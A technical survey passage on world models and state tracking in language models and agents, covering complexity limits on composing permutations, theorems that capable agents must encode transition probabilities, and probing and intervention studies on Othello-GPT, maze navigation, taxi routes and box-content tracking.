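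Composing permutations is the standard hard case. Five mugs hang on five hooks, the history lists a thousand rearrangements, such as "swap the mugs on hooks 2 and 5" or "move every mug one hook to the right", and the task is to find where the blue mug ends up. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the ones before it, and changing their order usually changes the answer. In 1989 David Barrington proved that this problem is complete for $NC^1$, meaning that every problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it for histories of every length, they could solve everything in $NC^1$.

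Many kinds of state tracking are easier. If the log states facts such as "the mug is now in the third cupboard", the agent only has to find the latest one. To tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, it can check whether the number of flips is odd. Some simplified transformers can't do even this, though. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that results in this field depend heavily on modelling choices: a network can't compute whether a count is odd if each attention head can attend to only one position, while versions that average over positions are stronger but still within a $TC^0$-type limit.

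The claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations assumes $TC^0 \neq NC^1$. Most complexity theorists believe this, but it was still unproved in September 2026, when *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) assumed a slightly stronger version. From this it derives that random sequences of permutations are hard too, not just specially constructed ones. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) brings the problem closer to belief states. It uses a group of permutations to construct a hidden Markov model, a system whose unseen state changes and produces observations, on which constant-depth threshold circuits fail. This result also assumes $TC^0 \neq NC^1$.

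Complexity theory moved quickly in the autumn of 2026, so the status of the assumption could change at short notice. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the November proof that VP ≠ VNP the field's most important result of the year so far. That proof doesn't settle the assumption, because it concerns circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying and has no known consequence for $TC^0$ and $NC^1$.

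Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If the model writes down where all five mugs are after each rearrangement, it only has to apply one change to the previous line each time. Every written token goes back into the context, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, credit Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, with showing that chain of thought (reasoning written out before an answer) eases the limit set by the number of layers. An agent writes something at every step, but a log of commands doesn't have the same effect because it doesn't contain the intermediate states.

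### What competence implies about an agent's knowledge

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned at least an approximation of its environment's transition function. This result is about what an agent must know if it acts well, whereas the discussion so far has been about what an agent could compute from its history.

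They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy that maps a history and a goal to an action. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and $n$ is called its depth. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

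The proof recovers the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a kettle's switch starts the kettle with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find that number by questioning a robot:

1. The researcher sets a goal that begins with pressing a green or a red button and continues with ten attempts to start the kettle, resetting it each time.
2. After green, the robot succeeds if the kettle starts at most $r$ times. After red, it succeeds if the kettle starts more than $r$ times.
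3. The researcher repeats the question for every $r$ from 0 to 10 and notes only which button the robot would press.
4. At $r = 6$, red wins with probability 0.65, so an optimal robot presses red. At $r = 7$, green wins with probability 0.62, so it presses green. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7.

A less capable robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. With $p$ for the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues give this bound on the error:

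$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. For a rare transition with $p = 0.001$, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may hold almost no information about rare events. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

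Their experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents violated the theorem's central assumption because each failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average and allows the agent to act at random. However, part of the error bound is proportional to the average shortfall in performance and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper.

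Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Their theorem supports this for agents that are good at certain goals, but those goals are almost questions about the transition probabilities. For example, an agent that bets well on how often a kettle starts must know how often it starts. The proof assumes competence at only a small set of such bets, not every possible goal, so the assumption is easier to meet. Even so, an agent that succeeds at ordinary tasks may not meet it. Where the assumption fails, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that the same behaviour can fit more than one set of transition probabilities, so watching the agent can't identify the true set. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent at a certain set of intended outcomes has a partial model, covering the actions that serve them.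 This narrower claim may suit LLM agents better.

The theorem also does not establish where the model is. The model that Richens and colleagues recover is a property of the policy, the whole mapping from histories and goals to actions, and they say they have not shown how the agent uses it. In a bare network, the knowledge has to pass through the activations, since these produce the action. But an LLM agent's policy also includes its harness, notes and tools. An agent that looked up every probability in a simulator would pass the test even if its LLM had learned nothing about the environment beyond how to consult the simulator.

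### When part of the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues prove their result only for environments the agent can see completely, which excludes nearly everything LLM agents do. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this restriction, as well as the one to deterministic agents, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. (At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets every time and reveal nothing.)

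The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The agent uses all its knowledge in its first choice, when it places its bet. After that, it can do no better than move at random until the required transitions have happened. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This second case seems closer to practice, because users can judge an agent only by what somebody eventually observes.

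Nayebi's results for hidden states concern what an agent must remember to bet well on future observations. Classical theory shows that a belief state is enough for acting well, but not that an agent needs one. Nayebi proves that an agent needs to distinguish in memory between any two histories that call for opposite, confident predictions. For example, suppose two equally common histories end with the robot facing the same closed cupboard. In one it has just put the mug inside, and in the other it has just taken the mug out. The robot must bet on whether it will see the mug when it opens the door, again with a 10% chance of overlooking it. If its memory is the same in both cases, it can win at most 55% of its bets, compared with 95% if it remembers the difference.

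Yamin and colleagues prove something similar for whole environments. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories by that point. Neither result requires the memory to contain probabilities, and a log line such as "took the mug out" is enough.

### Predictions for LLM agents

An agent with its complete history in context meets these memory requirements automatically, because different histories are different texts. The requirements become harder to meet once the history is compacted into a summary. If two histories that call for different actions produce the same summary, the agent can't tell them apart by reasoning from it, and will sometimes choose the wrong action unless it gathers the missing information again.

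The results on circuits predict that for a model answering in a single pass, rearrangements should eventually become harder to track than simple updates as the history grows, and that writing down intermediate states should help. They don't predict failure at any particular length. A network can combine permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so ten rounds are enough to reduce a thousand rearrangements to a single one. Large models have dozens of layers, so one that loses track after a dozen swaps probably hasn't run out of layers. More likely, it never learned this method in training. When a model writes out the steps, a mistake in one line carries over into the next. At 99.9% accuracy per line, with independent errors, it would get through a thousand lines without a mistake only 37% of the time.

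Success on long tasks is weaker evidence of a world model than the Richens theorem might suggest. A coding agent's environment often violates the theorem's assumptions, because other people change the files and a deleted database may be impossible to recover. The agent can also manage with less knowledge by checking more often. Richens and colleagues recall Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and a computer's file system is unusually easy to consult. For example, an agent that lists the folder after every rename doesn't have to work out the combined effect of the renames.

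## Do a model's activations encode the state of the world?

If an LLM answers without writing anything first, whatever it has worked out about the present state must be in its activations. The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* defends the strong view that LLMs form a world model in their activations and that the tokens are only its interface. Most of the evidence comes from board games, small mazes and stories about beakers, because researchers know the true state at every step and can compare it with the activations.

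### How a probe works

An LLM computes a list of numbers for every token at every layer (2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models). Nobody decides in advance what these numbers mean. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether they contain the location of a mug that people in a story keep moving between three cupboards:

1. The researcher gives the model thousands of such stories and saves the activations at one layer and one token, for example the last token of each story.
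2. Each list of activations gets a label, the cupboard where the mug really ends up.
3. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. The probe then has to locate the mug in new stories.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. With $x$ for the activations and $W$ for a table of weights with one row per cupboard, it computes

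$$p(\text{cupboard} \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Each row of $W$ gives one weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities.

A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't encode the state. If the mug ends up in the first cupboard in 80% of the stories, a probe that always answers "first" scores 80%. A network with random weights also passes on some information about its input, so researchers often train the same probe on an untrained network and compare the scores. A powerful probe may work out the answer itself from activations that only list the moves. A linear probe can do little more than take a weighted sum, so its success is better evidence that the network computed the answer. If it fails, the network may still encode the fact in a more complicated way.

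A probe may also detect a fact that has no effect on what the model does, a limitation that *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) stresses. To find out whether a model uses a fact, researchers change the activations to represent a different state and check whether the output changes to match.

### Beakers and locked doors

In an early study of this kind, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) further trained two language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. Some texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Others come from a text adventure with chests, keys and doors, where taking the only key out of a chest leaves the chest empty, although the text doesn't mention it. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the final state of each beaker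 or object from the models' activations at the words for it.

| Source of the answer | Beakers: one beaker right | Beakers: whole state right | Adventure: one object or pair right | Adventure: whole state right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

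For a single beaker, T5 is only about 11 points ahead of a random network. The gap is clearer for whole states, but the probe recovered only one in seven of them.

The intervention is more convincing. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts in which the beakers started with the same contents, but the first text ended by emptying the first beaker and the second by emptying the second. They took the activations from the first text and replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding activations from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, which should represent both beakers as empty. T5 then wrote a next instruction that made sense with both beakers empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the unmixed activations.

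The probes decoded a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that described its original contents. This is possible because BART and T5 encode the whole text at once. In most current LLMs, activations never depend on later text, so those at the first mention of a beaker can't reflect what happens to it afterwards.

### A board that nobody showed the network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can alter squares far from where the new disc was placed.

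*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal Othello games. The model received only lists of moves and was told nothing about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

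They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with two layers got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with near 26% on the untrained network. That gap suggests that the trained network, not the probe, had computed most of the board state.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in which the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The same rule for legal moves then works for both sides. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a single linear probe for colour can't follow that switch because it computes one fixed weighted sum of the activations. With the labels "mine",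 "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, which is about one error in every four 64-square boards.

Both teams also edited the network's representation of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of missing and extra moves from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, down from 2.59), which is hard to explain if the network relies on remembered sequences. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

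However, the network doesn't always compute the whole board before it finds the legal moves. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board encoded in the activations still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts.

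OthelloGPT may also use shortcuts to compute the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, presents evidence that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small area of the board. One rule might be that a disc just placed on A4 probably flips B4 if B4 and C4 are already occupied. The report doesn't rule out a general algorithm alongside these rules, and one reader commented that such a collection may be close to the best this architecture can do. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) to automate the search for neurons that encode such rules. The intervention results still hold, since the board can be read from the activations and affects the moves. But unlike the real rules of Othello, local rules learned from random games could fail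 in positions that don't resemble those games.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the result isn't unique to Othello-GPT. Whether it extends beyond Othello is less clear. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the wider world is open-ended and noisy, unlike an Othello board. It also notes that even probes trained on random projections of the moves show a faint, jumbled outline of the board, so part of the apparent structure may come from the probing method.

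### The whole state or only what the task needs

A network can hardly predict legal Othello moves without encoding much of the board, so Othello can't show whether networks encode a general description of the world or only what is useful for their task. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) separated the two with a planning task in which the model is an agent facing a row of containers. It can step left or right, pick up an object or put one down. The prompt gives the starting arrangement, the desired one and the actions so far.

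A description of this world can be more or less complete. To predict the result of any action, the model needs the location of every object. To judge how good each action is, it needs less, such as its own position and the contents of the nearest container. To choose the best action, it needs only the identity and direction of the next object to handle.

Li, Cao and Cheung probed several LLMs at the last token before the answer. They report a recovery rate, on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. These are some of the results for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, after further training on the task had raised its success rate from 3% to 88%:

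| Fact | Needed for | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | Neither predicting nor planning | 18 |
| Contents of every container | Predicting the results of actions | 8 |
| Contents of the nearest container | Judging how good each action is | 91 |
| Direction of the next object to handle | Choosing the best action | 92 |

The last of these rates was only 18 before the extra training. In a variant where the agent also had to paint objects, a fact about colour went from unreadable (0) to partly readable (38). Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that training strengthens the information that serves the goal and that the model mostly drops the rest while producing its answer.

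The drop occurs only at the last token. Probes of the activations at the words for the objects recovered their locations at a rate of about 96. Some of that may be trivial, because the prompt states where each object starts. Still, a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so there is little need for the last token's activations to encode every object's location.

### A blurred map of a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) probed gpt-oss-20b while it acted as an agent navigating a grid to a goal cell, one move at a time. At every step, the prompt contained the entire grid as text, with one token per cell. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and from open floors to mazes.

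The researchers took activations, mostly at layer 15, from the tokens just before the model began to reason. The probe had to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall or open. Its predictions for all the cells form what the researchers call a cognitive map.

A two-layer probe classified around 70% of cells correctly, with a peak of 75.7% on 11×11 grids. This accuracy somewhat overstates what the activations encode if the outer cells are always walls, as in the examples shown, because a probe could learn those cells from their coordinates alone. They make up a third of an 11×11 grid. The positions of the agent and the goal are more informative. The probe located them exactly less often as the grids grew, but even at 15×15 its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true cell. Always guessing the centre would miss by about six steps.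 The probe identified inner walls poorly, so the map it recovered shows roughly where the agent and the goal are, but not the detailed layout.

A linear probe scored only 39.1% on the 11×11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. Their design makes that hard to judge, because in a linear probe of this form the activations raise or lower the score for "wall" by the same amount at every cell. The probe therefore has almost no way to predict walls in different places for different grids, however the model encodes them.

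The map became harder to decode from the activations once the model had reasoned about its move. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate. But a separate probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from information about the surroundings to information for choosing an action, much as Llama 2's last token mostly held what its next action required.

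They had less success showing that the model uses the map, although its moves were broadly consistent with it. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Doing it at all layers did change the move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the last token before the move. That proves little, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model another grid, and replacing them just before the move largely copies the other run's decision.

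The study also can't show whether the model remembers what it no longer sees. Arghal and colleagues tried a version that hid each cell until the agent came near, but dropped it because both gpt-oss-20b and the stronger GPT-5.1 kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends.

### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model's predictions fit a consistent world, regardless of what its activations contain. They trained transformers on Manhattan routes based on real taxi rides. Each route is a text listing the origin, the destination and the compass directions between them. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

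All three gave a valid next turn almost every time, and 97% of the first model's routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. But a model can make valid predictions while encoding very little about the world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random, regardless of the board's state, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

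They therefore devised two tests, which a small street grid can illustrate:

- **Compression.** "East, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner. Anything a driver can do after one route is possible after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Two different corners both have a street going north, but only one of those streets has a turning to the west. The model should accept "north, west" from that corner and reject it from the other. Checking only the next turn would miss this difference.

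A model accepts a continuation if it gives every direction in it a probability above 1%. The compression test is strict because a pair of routes fails if the model accepts even one continuation after one route but not the other. For distinction, recall is the share of real differences that the model gets right, and precision is the share of real differences among those its predictions imply.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random valid one and let the model continue.

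| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe finds the current corner | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction: precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction: recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per step | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
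| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The drop at 1% is worse than it looks, because the model seems to have failed on almost every route that included a detour. Shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens. If the test routes were similar in length, only about a third of them would have included a detour, and about a third of all test routes failed.

The model's low recall may be a result of training only on shortest routes, which could lead it to reject valid streets that go the wrong way even if it represents them internally. This doesn't explain the compression score, because the shortest way on from a corner depends only on the corner and the destination.

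Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm kept to real streets wherever it could, but the map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. A map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes weren't just occasional slips. Yet the same model handled nearly all detours, so navigating them evidently didn't require a coherent map.

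On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, while the version trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it. The earlier probes had also been less accurate on the championship version, where the best of them got about six squares per board wrong, compared with one for the random-game version. Vafa and colleagues also gave LLMs puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on compression, though this result is weak evidence about today's models.

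*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a related test for chess. The test compares the legal moves in the position an LLM predicts with those in the real position, so an error counts for more if it changes which moves the players can make. Like the tests by Vafa and colleagues, it doesn't require access to activations, so it can also be used on closed commercial models.

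### What each method can establish

In the taxi model trained on shortest routes, a probe found the right corner 91% of the time, but the model treated two ways of reaching the same corner alike only 10% of the time. Both results can be correct, because the activations may contain the corner along with traces of the route, and the predictions may depend on both. The probe can't reveal the route's influence because it is trained to extract only the corner.

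An accurate probe with good controls therefore supports only the claim that part of the state is available at a certain layer and token. The interventions on Othello-GPT and T5 support the stronger claim that the network uses this information, though only for small networks in very simple worlds. A model that fails the compression test may still represent the state, but its predictions depend on something besides the state, and the detours suggest that this can matter a great deal in practice.

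The evidence for LLM agents is weaker. The map in gpt-oss-20b describes a grid that was already in the prompt, and no narrow intervention has shown that the model relies on the map. Together, the map and the container task results suggest that when an LLM makes a decision, its activations hold a rough summary of what matters for the goal, while the details stay in the context, where the model can look them up. This works only while the context still contains those details and they remain accurate.

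## Is the state updated step by step or worked out when it is needed?

A model could compute the rough summary in its activations as it reads, revising its picture of the world after each change. Or it could wait until it has to answer a question or choose an action, and only then gather the relevant changes from the text. Suppose the log records that the milk went into the fridge and that somebody later put it on the table. A model that updates as it reads represents "milk on the table" as soon as it has read the second event. A model that waits has two separate events in its context and connects them only when the robot needs milk.

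### Why a running picture is awkward for a transformer

The recurrent networks in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent and in Dreamer are built to update their state at every step. A transformer has no such recurrence. It computes a token's activations at each layer from the activations of that token and earlier ones at the layer below. If it works out at layer 3 where a mug is after one move, it can use that result to work out the next move only at layer 4 or higher. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that step-by-step updating therefore pushes the state deeper into the network until no layers are left.

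A state that appears only in deep layers is also unavailable to the shallow layers that process the next words. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank but, when then asked about an ATM, replied that Fred would very likely find one there. Newer models make this mistake much less often. According to Mozer and colleagues, transformers often avoid the depth problem by keeping the entire history and selecting the relevant parts only when they are needed.

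### Combining swaps in a tree

Changes can be combined without updating the state one change at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to output the arrangement after every change.

Here is a short sequence of this kind, with mugs A to E on hooks 1 to 5:

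| Change | Mugs on hooks 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| Swap hooks 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap hooks 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap hooks 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| Swap hooks 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

Working down the table takes four sequential steps, while a tree-like scan takes two. One layer merges the first two swaps into a single rearrangement (the mug on hook 1 goes to hook 3, the one on 2 goes to 1, and the one on 3 goes to 2) and also merges the last two swaps. The next layer joins the two results, which sends mug A from hook 1 to hook 3 and then to hook 5. The network can therefore reach the final answer without computing the arrangement after the third swap.

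Write $m_{t,0}$ for change number $t$, and $m_{t,l}$ for the merged rearrangement that ends at change $t$ after $l$ rounds. With the dot again meaning "followed by", the rule is:

$$m_{t,l} = m_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1} \cdot m_{t,\,l-1}$$

In the pairwise method described earlier, each round doubles the number of changes covered. Some of the trained models appear to use this method.

Other models started with a shortcut called parity. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps, and the number of swaps needed to build a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. To find the parity of the result, a network only has to count the odd changes, regardless of their order. The example has four swaps, so the result is even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. D C E A B is impossible because it is one swap away from the right answer, but C E D B A is still possible. A tree-like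 scan then has to find the right arrangement among those that remain.

To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the correct final answer changed too. They then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model updates the state step by step, the stretch of early tokens that no longer affects the answer should grow by one token per layer. In the trained models it grew roughly exponentially, as expected if the rearrangements are combined in a tree. The probe results agreed, and no model showed signs of step-by-step simulation. In the parity models, probes could read the parity at earlier layers than the arrangement.

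Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly. The models with the plain tree generally handled longer sequences and learned faster. The parity models failed on the exact arrangement at a shorter length than on parity, so at lengths in between, they reliably got odd or even right but the arrangement wrong.

Which method a model learned depended on small differences in training. About half the GPT-2 models learned each method. Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree method if they had been pretrained on text and the parity method if they started from random weights. Training a model to predict parity before the main task made it learn the parity method, even if it was a pretrained Pythia that would otherwise have learned the tree. Untrained models always learned the tree method if they were first trained to predict the next token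 in artificial documents where some symbols tended to occur together. Training on random symbols did not have this effect.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, show that such a shortcut can persist through long training. They trained a transformer on rearrangements of four objects for five million updates, and it stayed reasonably accurate only for the first nine changes. From the 17th change to the 100th, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but within the right parity it found the exact arrangement only 8.28% of the time, about what guessing among the 12 arrangements with that parity would give. In their standard setup, shuffling the earlier changes hardly affected such predictions, and the same pattern appeared with other facts that don't depend on order. The early limit is unsurprising because most of their transformers had three or four layers, enough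 for 8 or 16 changes if each layer doubles the span. Some recurrent networks of similar size did learn to track five objects exactly.

These experiments show what a transformer can learn when the training target is the complete state after every change, which ordinary text rarely provides. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues turned the permutation task into code traces that print the state only occasionally, and trained networks to predict the next token (*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, 2026). Certain recurrent networks did well, but transformers still failed. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) presents evidence that transformers learn largely separate solutions to the permutation task for each sequence length. This would be unlikely if they had learned one general rule for updating a state.

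### Seven boxes and one question

Tang and colleagues tested whether models trained on ordinary text and code keep track of the current state as they read. In their task, the apple might start in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2, and four more boxes follow. The text then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple. A text can include up to twelve such changes.

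The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on activations at the final "the" in CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The global probes predicted which of the seven boxes an object was in, or that it was in none. The local probes predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. On only the objects mentioned in the text, the global probes scored below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12, and the local probes scored close to 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.

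The gap is real, but 0.9 overstates how well the local probes did, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box in question. The probes identified 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were there. A low global score at the last token would also be expected if the model keeps only what it needs for its answer, as in the container task of Li, Cao and Cheung. The model could still update a state step by step earlier in the text, so Tang and colleagues probed the box number in each change for the contents of that box at that point. There the probes identified only 29% of the objects present, with 13% precision. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, gave broadly similar results.

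Results from a different dataset support the same conclusion. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence in simple stories where people carry objects between rooms. Probes that saw one sentence's activations at a time located the objects only 42 to 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 98.1% with a more elaborate decoder that carried its own estimate from one sentence to the next and applied the rule that a held object moves with its holder. But the same decoder reached 98.5% when the model's activations were replaced with the bare input codes for the words of the current sentence. The decoder was doing the tracking, so we can infer little about the language model from its accuracy.

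Tang and colleagues conclude that, once the question has named Box 1, the model gathers the relevant changes to that box in parallel rather than applying them in order, one layer after another. If it applied them in order, the box's earlier contents should be readable at earlier layers than its final contents. They found that accuracy in reading both peaked at about the same layers and was lower for the earlier contents.

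CodeLlama-13B is a weak subject for these tests because it gave a box's exact contents only 12.6% of the time when one change had affected the box and the box wasn't empty. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91% on one-change problems with two worked examples in the prompt but only 29% without them, and the researchers ran the probes without them. They also found signs that worked examples can alter the mechanism. Low accuracy is less of a problem for the test across layers, which used only questions that the model answered correctly.

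### How the model handles "put"

Tang and colleagues then traced which attention heads CodeLlama uses. An attention head is a part of a layer that selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Four groups of heads account for much of the model's behaviour after a sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1":

1. At the "1" in that sentence, heads in early layers read the phrase and record the watch's place in the order of objects.
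2. At the "1" in the question, heads in middle layers look back to the earlier "1" and copy that place.
3. At the final "the", other middle-layer heads collect the place from the "1" in the question.
4. Also at the final "the", heads in later layers use the place to find the word "watch" in the text and make it more likely as the next word.

The middle of this chain carries a position in the text. When the researchers copied in the position from a text with a different order, the model named whichever object occupied that position in the original text. A similar chain, with partly different heads, handles objects from the opening description.

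Nothing in the chain merges old and new contents into one list for Box 1. That may help explain why, on problems with a single put, CodeLlama's first object was right 91% of the time but its complete list was right only 19% of the time. The complete list was usually wrong because CodeLlama often named either the original objects or the added ones and seldom both.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

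Removing an object is harder for a system that looks things up, because the text still contains the sentence that put the object there. The model seems to handle this by tagging the jar as removed when it reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", which later makes "jar" less likely as an answer.

Probes could read the tag at both the word for the object and the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased it at the object's word, the model listed the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the activations contain information about which box lost the object, but the model evidently makes little use of it and suppresses the object wherever it is. Most of the other models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, also showed some suppression when the removal concerned a box other than the one being asked about, though less than when it concerned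 that box.

In the standard task this shortcut is harmless because each object exists only once. But suppose Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. A sentence removes the pill from Box 0, and the model is then asked what is in Box 3. The right answer is the jar and the pill, but the model answers with the jar alone. The tag is attached to the word "pill" in the removal sentence and has no effective link to Box 0, so it also suppresses the pill in Box 3.

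Tang and colleagues predicted three failures of this kind and tested each on 300 texts. For the texts where the failure occurred, they erased the tag at a single layer and checked whether the missing object came back. The table gives the result for the best layer.

| Situation | Object wrongly missing: CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired: CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
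| The text removes an object from a box it was never in | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it into another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first row is the least clear failure, because a person asked to remove the hat from Box 0, when the only hat is in Box 3, might also conclude that the hat should go. The second row is a clear failure. In the third row, the larger model almost never failed, so it must do more than apply an unordered tag. Because it failed so rarely, its repair rate is based on only a few texts.

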